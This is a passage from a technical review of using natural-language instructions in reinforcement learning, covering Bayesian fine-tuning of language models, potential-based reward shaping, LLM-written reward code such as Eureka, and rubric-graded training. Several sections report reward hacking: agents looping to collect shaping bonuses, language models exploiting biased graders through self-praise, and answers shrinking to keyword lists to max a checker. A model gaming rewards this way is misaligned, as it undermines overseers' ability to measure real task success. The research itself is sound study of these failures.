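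| Expected reward over ten deliveries | Always follow the instruction | Start at 4 to 1 and update |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a correct instruction | 8.00 | 7.93 |
| Trials with a wrong instruction | 2.00 | 5.79 |
| Average if instructions are always right | 8.00 | 7.93 |
| Average if 20% are wrong | 6.80 | 7.50 |

If the instructions are always right, the best policy is always to follow them. Unrewarded red boxes still occur in training, but only by chance, and a network that reacts to them earns less reward, so training does not teach it to doubt the instruction. If 20% of the instructions are wrong, updating earns 0.70 more per trial than always following them. No other policy does better on this training set, because a delivery of either colour is equally informative and the robot therefore loses no information by choosing the more probable one.

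The designer doesn't have to tell the network that the rate is 20%, because the network can learn it from the rewards. The same calculation gives different levels of trust when the training set has a different share of wrong instructions. With 10% wrong, the starting odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the instruction, as in the original red-box example. With 1% wrong, they are 99 to 1, and the robot would need four unrewarded red boxes in a row before it switched.

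How much the robot trusts instructions therefore depends on its training distribution, and may not suit the place where it works. A robot trained only on correct instructions would lose 0.70 per trial in a warehouse where 20% of instructions were wrong. A robot trained with 20% wrong instructions would lose only 0.07 per trial where all of them were correct. With these numbers, a designer who doesn't know the real error rate should include some wrong instructions in training.

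This calculation describes a perfectly trained network. A real one may learn the rate only roughly, especially if wrong instructions are rare. It may also encounter histories that were rare in training. Ten unrewarded red boxes in a row would occur in about one in 10 million trials with correct instructions, so training would barely shape the network's response to them. Learning to switch also depends on the network's design. LA-MAML could not learn it even from the 20% set, because its weights depend only on the instruction once training is over. Singla and colleagues used reliable, templated instructions and left noisy or incomplete ones to future work, so their experiments don't test the prediction.

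The training also treats instructions and reward unequally. An instruction counts as wrong only if it disagrees with the reward that the network is trained to maximise. If the network observes that same reward during the trial, it can learn to distrust instructions but not the observed reward. To teach it that the observed reward might be faulty, the designer would need some trials in which that reward differs from the true reward used in the loss.

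### Language models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant

Another approach is to train a language model to copy the behaviour of a program that does explicit Bayesian updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and is then told which one the user preferred. Each of the 624 possible users has a hidden reward function over departure time, duration, stops and price. The program being copied, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with every reward function equally probable and updates the probabilities after each choice.

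The researchers fine-tuned three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on ten conversations between the Assistant and each user. For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations with an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. To measure updating, they tested each model on 100 new sets of flights after every round, without giving it feedback.

| Share of correct recommendations | After round 1 | After round 5 |
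|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before fine-tuning | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained on the oracle | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

All three models did better when trained on the Assistant's recommendations than on the oracle's, even though many of the Assistant's early recommendations were wrong. A likely reason is that the oracle recommends the right flight in the first round, before the conversation contains any evidence for it, while the Assistant's guesses follow from the evidence so far. The training also transferred to other tasks, raising Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on a web-shopping task with real products.

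The fine-tuned models still fell short of the Assistant and agreed with it only about 80% of the time. Both the fine-tuned models and the Assistant did much worse when 500 human participants replaced the users. The participants first stated their preferences and then chose flights that did not always match them. The fine-tuned models coped with this inconsistency better than the Assistant, which assumes that every choice reflects the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues did not fine-tune larger models or recent ones trained to reason in words, so it is unknown how much current systems would benefit.

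In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same models hold beliefs internally or only imitate the Assistant's answers. They trained linear probes, simple predictors that read a quantity from a network's internal activity. In the middle layers of the Bayesian-trained Gemma, the probes recovered an approximation of the Assistant's beliefs before and after an update. They were less accurate in the oracle-trained copy. When the researchers inserted a different belief about the user into those layers, the model's recommendations changed, but no single layer or word position accounted for the effect. The model therefore uses its encoded beliefs to some extent, but these results don't show that it computes Bayes' rule.

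It is less clear how widely the skill transfers. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a Bayesian teacher that also chooses which questions to ask. The model learned to write out its beliefs before each action. Its success at working out hidden circuits rose from 0% to 93%, and its average number of guesses in a word game fell from 32 to 3.4. But when the researchers left one kind of task out of training, the model showed little of the skill on it. The choice of tasks may explain why the other study found transfer and this one did not. Flights, hotels and shopping all involve inferring preferences from choices, whereas circuits and secret words differ in both what is hidden and what the agent can ask.

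Neither study required the model to weigh a stated instruction against later evidence. A designer could extend the method to the warehouse robot by giving the teacher a speaker model and generating trials in which some instructions are wrong. The designer would still have to choose the share of wrong instructions, and the language model would learn from that share how much to trust instructions.

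## Using language to shape rewards without changing the goal

A shaping reward is meant to speed up learning without changing the goal, but some bonuses that look harmless change which behaviour earns the most reward.

### A bonus that makes delivery a mistake

Suppose the robot needs five steps to carry a red box to the dock. The episode ends there with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for every step that matches the instruction, which here means every step taken with a red box in the gripper. A robot that delivers the box collects five bonuses and the reward:

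0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) + 0.9⁴ × 1 ≈ 0.82 + 0.66 = 1.48.

A robot that carries the box in circles forever collects 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy is never to deliver it. Without the bonus, delivery is worth 0.66 and circling nothing. Any bonus above 1/9 (about 0.11) has the same effect.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs in tasks that end. A bonus given only once per milestone can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

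### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

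[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this requirement also applies when a training episode stops at a step limit. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent's actions cannot affect. The expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

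The designer could give the robot's five positions before delivery potentials of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the final state a potential of 0. The robot then earns an extra 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12 on its first four steps and loses 0.8 on the last. These amounts add up to zero after discounting, so delivery is again worth 0.66. The robot also no longer gains by circling, because it earns 0.16 for moving from the second position to the third and loses 0.22 for moving back.

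Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. This gives a test for whether language only helps the agent to learn or also changes its objective. Language that affects only Φ cannot change which policy is best, provided the potentials cancel, but a bonus of another form may make the language part of the objective. A bonus that fails the test isn't always harmful, since delivery would still be the best policy with a bonus of 0.1 per step, but the designer has to establish that for each environment.

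### LEARN: a potential based on past actions

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) built LEARN, a system that creates a potential from instructions. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards in which the player crosses rooms full of ladders, ropes and enemies.

For training data, the researchers cut 20 recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips. Three online workers described each clip with an instruction, such as "go left jumping once". After the researchers removed generic remarks such as "Good game!", 6,870 descriptions remained, some of them vague or misspelt.

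LEARN's classifier takes a description and 18 fractions as input, but no screen images. The fractions give the share of time the player spent on each of the game's 18 actions. Matching pairs combine a description with the fractions from the play it describes. For the other pairs, the researchers swapped in a different description or generated the fractions at random. The classifier learned from 160,000 pairs to estimate the probability p_R that a description and a set of actions are related, and the probability p_U that they are not.

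When an agent later learns a task, LEARN computes the fractions f from all the agent's actions so far in the episode. The potential is φ(f) = p_R − p_U, which lies between −1 and 1, and the language reward is γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁). If the instruction is "go to the left and then go down the ladder", pressing left tends to raise the potential and earn a reward immediately. The researchers add the language reward, multiplied by a weight, to the reward for reaching the goal.

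The experiments covered 15 tasks, each with a fixed start and goal. Each task had three descriptions, with ten training runs per description. After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 for agents without it. The paper reports a 60% improvement, although the first average is 69% higher than the second. With the language reward, learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one, with no clear difference on the other three.

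The slower task had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". The classifier handled "jump" poorly, perhaps because players usually jump while moving left or right, and people use the same word for jumping left, jumping right and jumping in place. LEARN also can't use the objects named in an instruction such as "avoid the skulls", because the potential doesn't depend on what is on the screen.

### Whether the theorem covers past actions

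Ng and colleagues' theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state, but LEARN's potential depends on what the agent has done, so the same screen can have different potentials after different sequences of actions. Goyal and colleagues solve this by adding a count of each past action to the state. The potential then depends only on the enlarged state, as the theorem requires. The counts affect neither the game nor its reward, so an optimal policy stays optimal when they are added.

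The telescoping sum gives the same answer more directly. The potentials cancel along any path, whether they depend on the screen, the past actions or both.

The final potential still has to be zero, and LEARN's published formula does not set it to zero. Unless the code does, γᵀφ(f_T) remains in the total and depends on which actions the agent used. Suppose γ is 0.9, the weight on the language reward is 1, and two routes lead to a goal worth 1. The first takes five steps and does not match the instruction (φ = −1), while the second takes seven steps and matches it perfectly (φ = 1). Under the game's own reward, the shorter route has the higher discounted return, 0.66 to 0.53. With the leftover potential included, the longer route has the higher return, 1.01 to 0.07, before subtracting the starting potential that both share. The theorem therefore does cover past actions, but only if the designer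 sets the final potential to zero.

### Narration and video

In *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) used a list of commands to train an agent to build as many marines (soldiers) as possible in the strategy game StarCraft II. A network learned from 150,000 examples to match game states with commands such as "build a supply depot". When the state matched the current command closely enough, the agent received a bonus and moved on to the next command. The agent built over 30 marines per game on average, compared with about five for an agent without shaping. It also received the network's representations of the state and command as inputs, so the bonus may not explain the whole gain.

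The agent receives this bonus only once per command, which prevents endless loops. However, the bonus is not a difference of potentials, so it could still change which policy is best.

LEARN does not take the screen as input. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) addressed this by replacing the action fractions with 15 video frames from each clip. It also used BERT, a pretrained language model, to process the descriptions. The paper reports about 1,760 successful episodes on the 15 tasks, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN.

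### Potentials from a vision-language model

These systems needed thousands of labelled examples from a single game. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a pretrained vision-language model, so a person only has to describe the goal. Their method, VLM-PBRS, works as follows:

1. The robot explores, and the system stores images from its camera.
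2. The system picks random pairs of images and asks the model which one is closer to the described goal.
3. A smaller network learns a score r for each image from these answers. It models the probability that image i beats image j as exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).
4. The system squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 to get the potential. Terminal states have a potential of zero.
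5. The robot trains on the task reward plus the shaping reward, and the system repeats the process with new images.

The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. A robot that ends an episode at the goal loses the potential it has built up, and a larger potential could make the total reward for that last step negative. The potential changes as the network learns, but Müller and Kudenko cite an earlier result that the guarantee also holds for changing potentials.

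They compared VLM-PBRS with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a similar score but uses it directly as a reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the task reward to that score. Across five tasks with simulated robot arms, VLM-PBRS always learned faster than an agent trained on the task reward alone. RL-VLM-F helped about as much on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three, where errors in the vision-language model's answers could lead the agent to a worse policy. There were only five training runs per method and task, but the result fits the theorem, since similar mistakes by the model did more harm when its scores were part of the objective.

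Across seven tasks, the model's answers were correct for only 48% to 75% of the image pairs, while always choosing the first image would have been correct for 49.5%. On the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance, shaping did only slightly better than the task reward alone.

### Potentials that do not cancel

A bonus that includes a difference of potentials can still change the objective. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately in *World Potential Model*. They use a frozen pretrained model to score, from 0 to 1, a language agent's progress through a series of milestones. Each step's reward includes γΦ(next) − Φ(now), where Φ is this score, but they discount later rewards by γρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. The potentials then no longer cancel, and the potential k steps ahead keeps a weight of γᵏ(1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹. Two runs with the same outcome can therefore earn different returns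 if one makes progress earlier.

The method raised success rates by 3 to 8 percentage points over training on outcomes alone, in all six combinations of three agent models and two text environments. Zhao and colleagues say their objective is not policy-invariant. The gains show that shaping can be useful without a guarantee of policy invariance, but the agent is now partly optimising for the pretrained model's judgements of progress.

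The same problem can arise by accident. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model split a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one. They argue that wrong scores can only slow learning. But their formula, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the same subgoal g for both potentials in a step, and the next step may start with a different subgoal.

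Suppose the robot completes "pick up a red box" with a potential of 1, and "carry it to the dock" then starts with a potential of 0. The next shaping term subtracts 0 instead of 1, so the robot keeps a bonus for each completed subgoal. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their claim numerically on a problem with three states, and the best policy stayed the same even with very large misleading potentials. That problem has no subgoals, so the check could not detect the leftover bonus.

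### What a wrong instruction does

Suppose the manager tells the warehouse robot to deliver red boxes, but the task is to deliver blue ones. As before, a red box then earns a reward with probability 0.2 and a blue box with probability 0.8. Each trip has two steps, picking up a box and delivering it. The designer follows the instruction and gives a potential of 0.7 to holding a red box and zero to every other state.

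With γ = 0.9, the agent gets a bonus of 0.63 for picking up a red box and a penalty of 0.7 for delivering it one step later. The penalty is discounted to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 at the time of the pick-up, so it exactly cancels the bonus.

| Expected discounted return per trip | Red box | Blue box |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Bonus of 0.63 for picking up a red box, with nothing taken back | 0.81 | 0.72 |

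The wrong instruction changes the best choice only when the robot keeps the bonus. Under potential-based shaping, it affects where the robot starts looking.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) analyzes Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. It shows that potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect on learning as raising the initial estimates for each state s by its potential, Φ(s). With the usual ways of choosing actions, the agent also behaves identically in both cases. A wrong instruction used for shaping therefore acts as a wrong initial estimate, which experience can correct, much as rewards can correct a mistaken task prior.

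Müller and Kudenko tested this by replacing the vision-language model with a labeller of fixed accuracy. In a door-opening task with 20 runs per setting, agents learned more efficiently when at least 60% of the labels were correct. When accuracy was below 50%, they tended to do worse at first than agents without shaping. But they still learned the task, even when every label was wrong, and eventually did better than the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made exploration more efficient.

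The same property is a disadvantage if the instruction is right and the observed reward is faulty. If the manager wants red boxes but the scanner rewards blue ones, potential-based shaping cannot make red the better choice.

### Limited training time and neural networks

The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which an agent may not have found when training stops. LEARN's final policies succeeded more than twice as often on average as those trained without language, although both groups had the same optimal policy, so many of the agents had probably not finished learning. When training time is limited, a misleading instruction could make agents succeed less often than they would without language.

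Some agents would never recover from a wrong instruction. Suppose the robot's estimates for picking up either box start at zero, and it always takes the box with the higher estimate. If it tries red first, the shaping reward lifts its estimate for red above zero. With more deliveries, this estimate settles near 0.18 without ever dropping to zero, so the robot never tries a blue box. Occasional random choices would let it discover that blue is better, but in larger problems this discovery can take far too long. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

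Reward shaping can fail within a limited training time even when the potential is perfect. Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as its potential. The best action then earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action earns less. When all the initial value estimates were 1, every action turned out worse than estimated, so the agent had to try them all. When they were −1, the first action it tried looked better than the untried ones. Neither agent converged within 100,000 steps, while an agent with initial estimates of zero learned quickly.

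Small steps forward can also receive a negative shaping reward. If γ is 0.9 and the current potential is 0.8, the next potential has to be at least 0.09 higher to avoid a negative shaping reward. An agent that moves slowly towards the goal may therefore learn at first to avoid the actions that get it there. Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can correct this, but it may also push the agent to end the episode too early or avoid ending it.

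Wiewiora's proof assumes a table with a separate estimate for each state and action. A neural network shares its weights across states, so a shaping reward in one state also changes the estimates for others. The telescoping sum does not depend on how the agent stores its policy, so the ranking of the policies the network can represent stays the same. But training may settle on a policy that isn't the best of these, and shaping can influence which policy that is. Müller and Kudenko found that VLM-PBRS, which trains neural networks, could recover from labels that were all wrong, but they tested this on only one task. In their more complex kitchen tasks, where the labels came from the vision-language model, learning was slower and less reliable than in the simpler ones.

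## Using language to write the reward function

Shaping assumes that the environment already rewards success, but for many instructions nobody has written such a reward. An engineer can program a check for whether one instruction has been carried out, but a robot that accepts ordinary sentences would need a check for every instruction it might receive. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". This instruction has many correct outcomes, because the shape can stand anywhere and face any direction, and the position of any blue blocks doesn't matter.

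Hand-written rewards are often poor even for a single task. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

The alternative is to derive the reward from the language instructions. The instructions then define the task, so there is no earlier goal to check against in the policy-invariance test.

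### Classifiers that recognise success

Bahdanau and colleagues trained two networks together. The policy reads an instruction c and acts. The reward model D(c, s) estimates the probability that state s fulfils the instruction, and the policy receives a reward of 1 whenever this probability is above 0.5.

The reward model learns from examples of success and failure. The successes come from a fixed collection of instructions paired with finished states, and the failures are states the agent reached while attempting an instruction. As the agent improves, more of these states are successes mislabelled as failures. The researchers therefore ranked the agent's states by D, discarded the top 75% as possible successes and used the rest as failures. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

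In a grid world with 990 instructions about the relative positions of blocks, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes without ever receiving the true reward, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward. However, the method needed a lot of data. Success reached only 60% with 8,000 examples, and the best results took more than 100,000.

The examples also determined what the words meant. "Above" could mean anywhere higher on the grid, but the researchers chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to use it for the square immediately above. The reward model had to learn this meaning from the finished states. If someone else had prepared the examples with a looser meaning in mind, the agent would have learned a different task from the same sentence.

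Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, applied this approach to real robot arms. They asked online workers to describe recordings of robot behaviour, including behaviour with no particular purpose. They then trained a classifier to judge whether the change between an initial image and a later one completed a given instruction. Its negative examples included images from recordings with other descriptions. They also included correct image pairs in reverse order, which taught the classifier to tell opening a drawer from closing it.

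The robot predicts the images that various sequences of actions would produce and chooses the sequence with the highest score. In simulation, this method did at least 25% better than imitating the recordings or aiming for a picture of the goal. It also carried out five instructions on a real arm, such as "open the right drawer". But a classifier that compares two images can't represent "close the drawer slowly". The images don't show how fast the drawer moved, so the robot would get full reward for slamming it.

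### Language models that score behaviour

Pretrained language models removed the need for thousands of labelled examples. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the user describes the desired behaviour once, in a prompt to GPT-3. After each training episode, a program adds to the prompt a written account of what the agent did and a question about whether this meets the user's objective. GPT-3's answer sets the reward, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

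One test used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The simulated users followed rules such as rejecting any offer below 30%. Instead of stating the rule, the prompt gave either ten labelled examples or one example with a short explanation. The one explained example was enough for GPT-3 to label new offers accurately. Without the explanation, its labelling accuracy fell by about 32% on average, and the trained agents' accuracy fell by about 29%.

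The two falls are similar because the agent learns whatever the language model rewards. Kwon and colleagues had the users' true reward functions in most of their experiments, but used them only for evaluation. During training, no other signal could have corrected a misunderstanding of the prompt.

### Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write a program that calculates the reward. Engineers can read and edit the program, and training doesn't require calling the language model after every episode. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 an instruction, a description of the environment as a set of Python classes, and some useful functions. They ran each program and returned any error messages to the model, which lowered the share of programs with errors from 10% to almost zero. This check doesn't detect programs that run without errors but reward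 the wrong thing.

On 13 of 17 tasks with simulated robot arms, policies trained on the generated rewards learned roughly as well as, or better than, those trained on rewards from human experts. The system also taught simulated robots six new movements, with success rates of 94% to 100%. These movements had no expert reward for comparison, so the researchers judged success by watching videos.

One instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, but the robot learned to lie the wrong way up. The instruction didn't specify an orientation, and the reward program rewarded the wrong one, so more training on that program wouldn't have corrected the error. After a person watched the video and explained how the torso should face, GPT-4 rewrote the program, and the robot lay down as intended under a new policy.

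### Eureka's loop

Eureka automates the revision by measuring how well each trained policy does. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code of the environment, without any existing reward code.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward programs. Each returns a total reward and the separate components that make it up, such as a reward for turning an object towards a target and a penalty for spinning it too fast.
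3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs.
4. A separate task metric F scores the policies. In the tasks with robot hands, F records only whether the policy succeeded.
5. The system keeps the program whose policy scored highest. It writes a summary of how F and each reward component changed during training.
6. GPT-4 reads that program and the summary, then writes 16 new candidates. It may change a constant, rewrite a component or add a new one.

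Ma and colleagues did five runs of five rounds each for every task, so they generated up to 400 reward programs per task.

The summary matters because F shows how well a policy did but not why. For example, a component that stays constant throughout training probably isn't helping the policy learn. When the researchers left out the component values and reported only F, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs also gave better results than 32 programs written at once, so revision helped more than asking for more first attempts.

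Eureka's rewards reportedly outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the more detailed results, they equalled or beat the experts' rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of the 20 in the other. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the total, so the figure appears to include ties. The benchmarks' training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts, but Eureka had the advantage of choosing among hundreds of programs using the metric that decided the comparison.

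Many of Eureka's rewards were very different from the human-written ones. A few were negatively correlated with them, yet produced much better policies. An engineer therefore can't reliably judge a reward program by how closely it matches what an expert would have written.

### Language proposes and the metric chooses

Ma and colleagues state the problem as finding the reward program R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R and F is the metric that scores it. The instruction doesn't appear in this expression, but it affects which programs GPT-4 proposes. Eureka is therefore a hybrid, in which the language model proposes objectives and the metric determines which one is kept.

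Suppose the designers of the red-box robot use this loop, with F as the share of deliveries that the scanner rewards. The manager wants boxes with red labels, but "deliver red boxes" could also refer to red cardboard. If some of the 16 programs reward red labels and others reward red cardboard, policies trained on the red-label programs will score higher on F, which resolves the ambiguity.

The loop can't help if the manager wants blue boxes but every program rewards red ones. All 16 policies then deliver red boxes and earn a reward about 20% of the time. If the designers measure each policy over 100 deliveries, the luckiest will probably score around 27%, and the loop will select it although it is no better than the others. The robot will deliver blue boxes only if the low scores prompt the language model to try another colour, and the manager's instruction gives it no reason to.

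### Who supplies the metric

In Eureka's experiments, the success metric came with the benchmarks. Anyone who uses the method on a new task has to decide what counts as success and find a way to measure it. This is often easier than writing a full reward function, because a test of whether the box arrived doesn't have to guide the robot there.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not match what people want, and that open-ended tasks may not have one. As an alternative, they had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what to change. When they showed 20 other people videos of the resulting policy and of one trained with the original metric, a large majority preferred the one shaped by the person's comments. It ran a little more slowly but more steadily, which suggests the metric had left out something people cared about.

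Later systems vary how they search for a reward and where its evaluation comes from. R\* both changes a reward's structure and tunes its parameters, while REvolve uses human feedback to guide the evolution of reward programs. *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of reward code, and *RHyVE* (2026) treats generated rewards as hypotheses to be verified.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines why generated rewards fail. Its main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for small grid worlds, with up to three revisions after short training runs. The experiments measured the success rate separately, so the generated reward could not change how success was judged.

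| Average success rate | Environment's reward only | One generated reward | Generated reward with revisions | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door and reach a goal (DoorKey-8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a room with lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

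The 58.3% for a single generated reward in the first task has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Most of this variation came from differences between reward programs that the model had written from the same description. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and collected a high reward but reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Training would have looked successful if measured only by the generated reward.

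The system flagged such cases when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This rule also raised false alarms. Removing the rule increased success in the corridor task from 71% to 100% in a small test with three runs per setting, apparently because it had triggered revisions to rewards that were already working.

It is unclear how much the revisions themselves contributed. The researchers later gave the one-attempt version the same environment description and warnings about common mistakes as the revised version, then compared the two on two tasks with three language models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing the best of three attempts by measured success also helped considerably, so selection may account for much of the benefit.

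### Rubrics for training language models

Developers now train language models in a similar way. They can check some answers automatically, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a sum. For answers such as medical advice or essays, they can write a rubric of weighted criteria and have another language model grade the answer against it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for an answer as

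r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. An automatically checked reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as whether the answer matches the known solution.

"Rubrics as Rewards" used language models to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, based on reference answers. It then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, rather than scoring each criterion separately and adding up the weighted results. Compared with training on an overall score given without a rubric, this version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond,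 a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain there may reflect answers that suited this grader. The GPQA-Diamond result is better evidence of real improvement because those questions have known answers.

The quality of the rubric affected scores. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them and 34.8% for rubrics written by people. A short, fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", also did worse than rubrics written for each question. A grader can instead apply a constitution, a longer set of general principles that covers every answer. The short list's poor result is only weak evidence about how well that would work.

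Because the weights are added up, an answer can also make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a rubric for the warehouse robot gives a weight of 1.0 to delivering a red box, 0.7 to using the right dock and 0.3 to leaving the label facing outwards. Gunjal and colleagues used these weights for essential, important and optional criteria. A blue box at the right dock with its label facing outwards earns (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. If a blue box takes less than half as long to deliver as a red one, the robot earns more reward per hour by ignoring the colour in its instruction.

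Developers often combine rubrics with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The system performed better with both than with either alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that checking only the final answer would have missed.

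### Graders with biases

Even when a rubric is good, the grader applying it may favour features that the rubric doesn't mention. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a grader. An answer earned an extra 0.5 if it contained certain words, a blessing, praise of itself or a particular format. The researchers tested each bias on two datasets and recorded the score without the bonus throughout training.

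In six of the eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. A model trained on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, while a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4. In the other two settings, the model never discovered the bonus, perhaps because the rewarded behaviour was too rare in its answers.

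The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, so that ordinary progress on the task made the feature more common. A bonus of 0.5 is large and easy to learn from, so these results don't show how often real graders cause the same problem. The problem is hard to notice because, without the separate score, Wang and colleagues would have seen only a rising reward.

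### Rewards that check only part of the request

An unbiased grader can still reward the wrong thing if its criteria cover only part of the instruction. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) examined IFTrain, a common dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. Each prompt combines a task with requirements that a program can check, such as using a certain word three times. The reward depends only on whether the answer meets these requirements, not on whether it does the task.

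The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on this data. After 180 steps, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0. On prompts that the model had not trained on, the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and after 390 steps it was down to 18. Some answers consisted only of the required words. Others had headings with nothing under them or repeated one phrase many times.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on their own dataset, LIFT-Train. Its prompts ask for a document on a given topic, and most of the reward depends on whether another language model judges that the sections contain the requested content. The answers did not collapse in this way.

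| Change in score after 180 steps, in percentage points | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable requirements) | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench (checkable requirements) | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench (content and checkable requirements) | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF (rubrics written by experts) | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench (mixed requirements written by people) | −0.8 | +0.3 |

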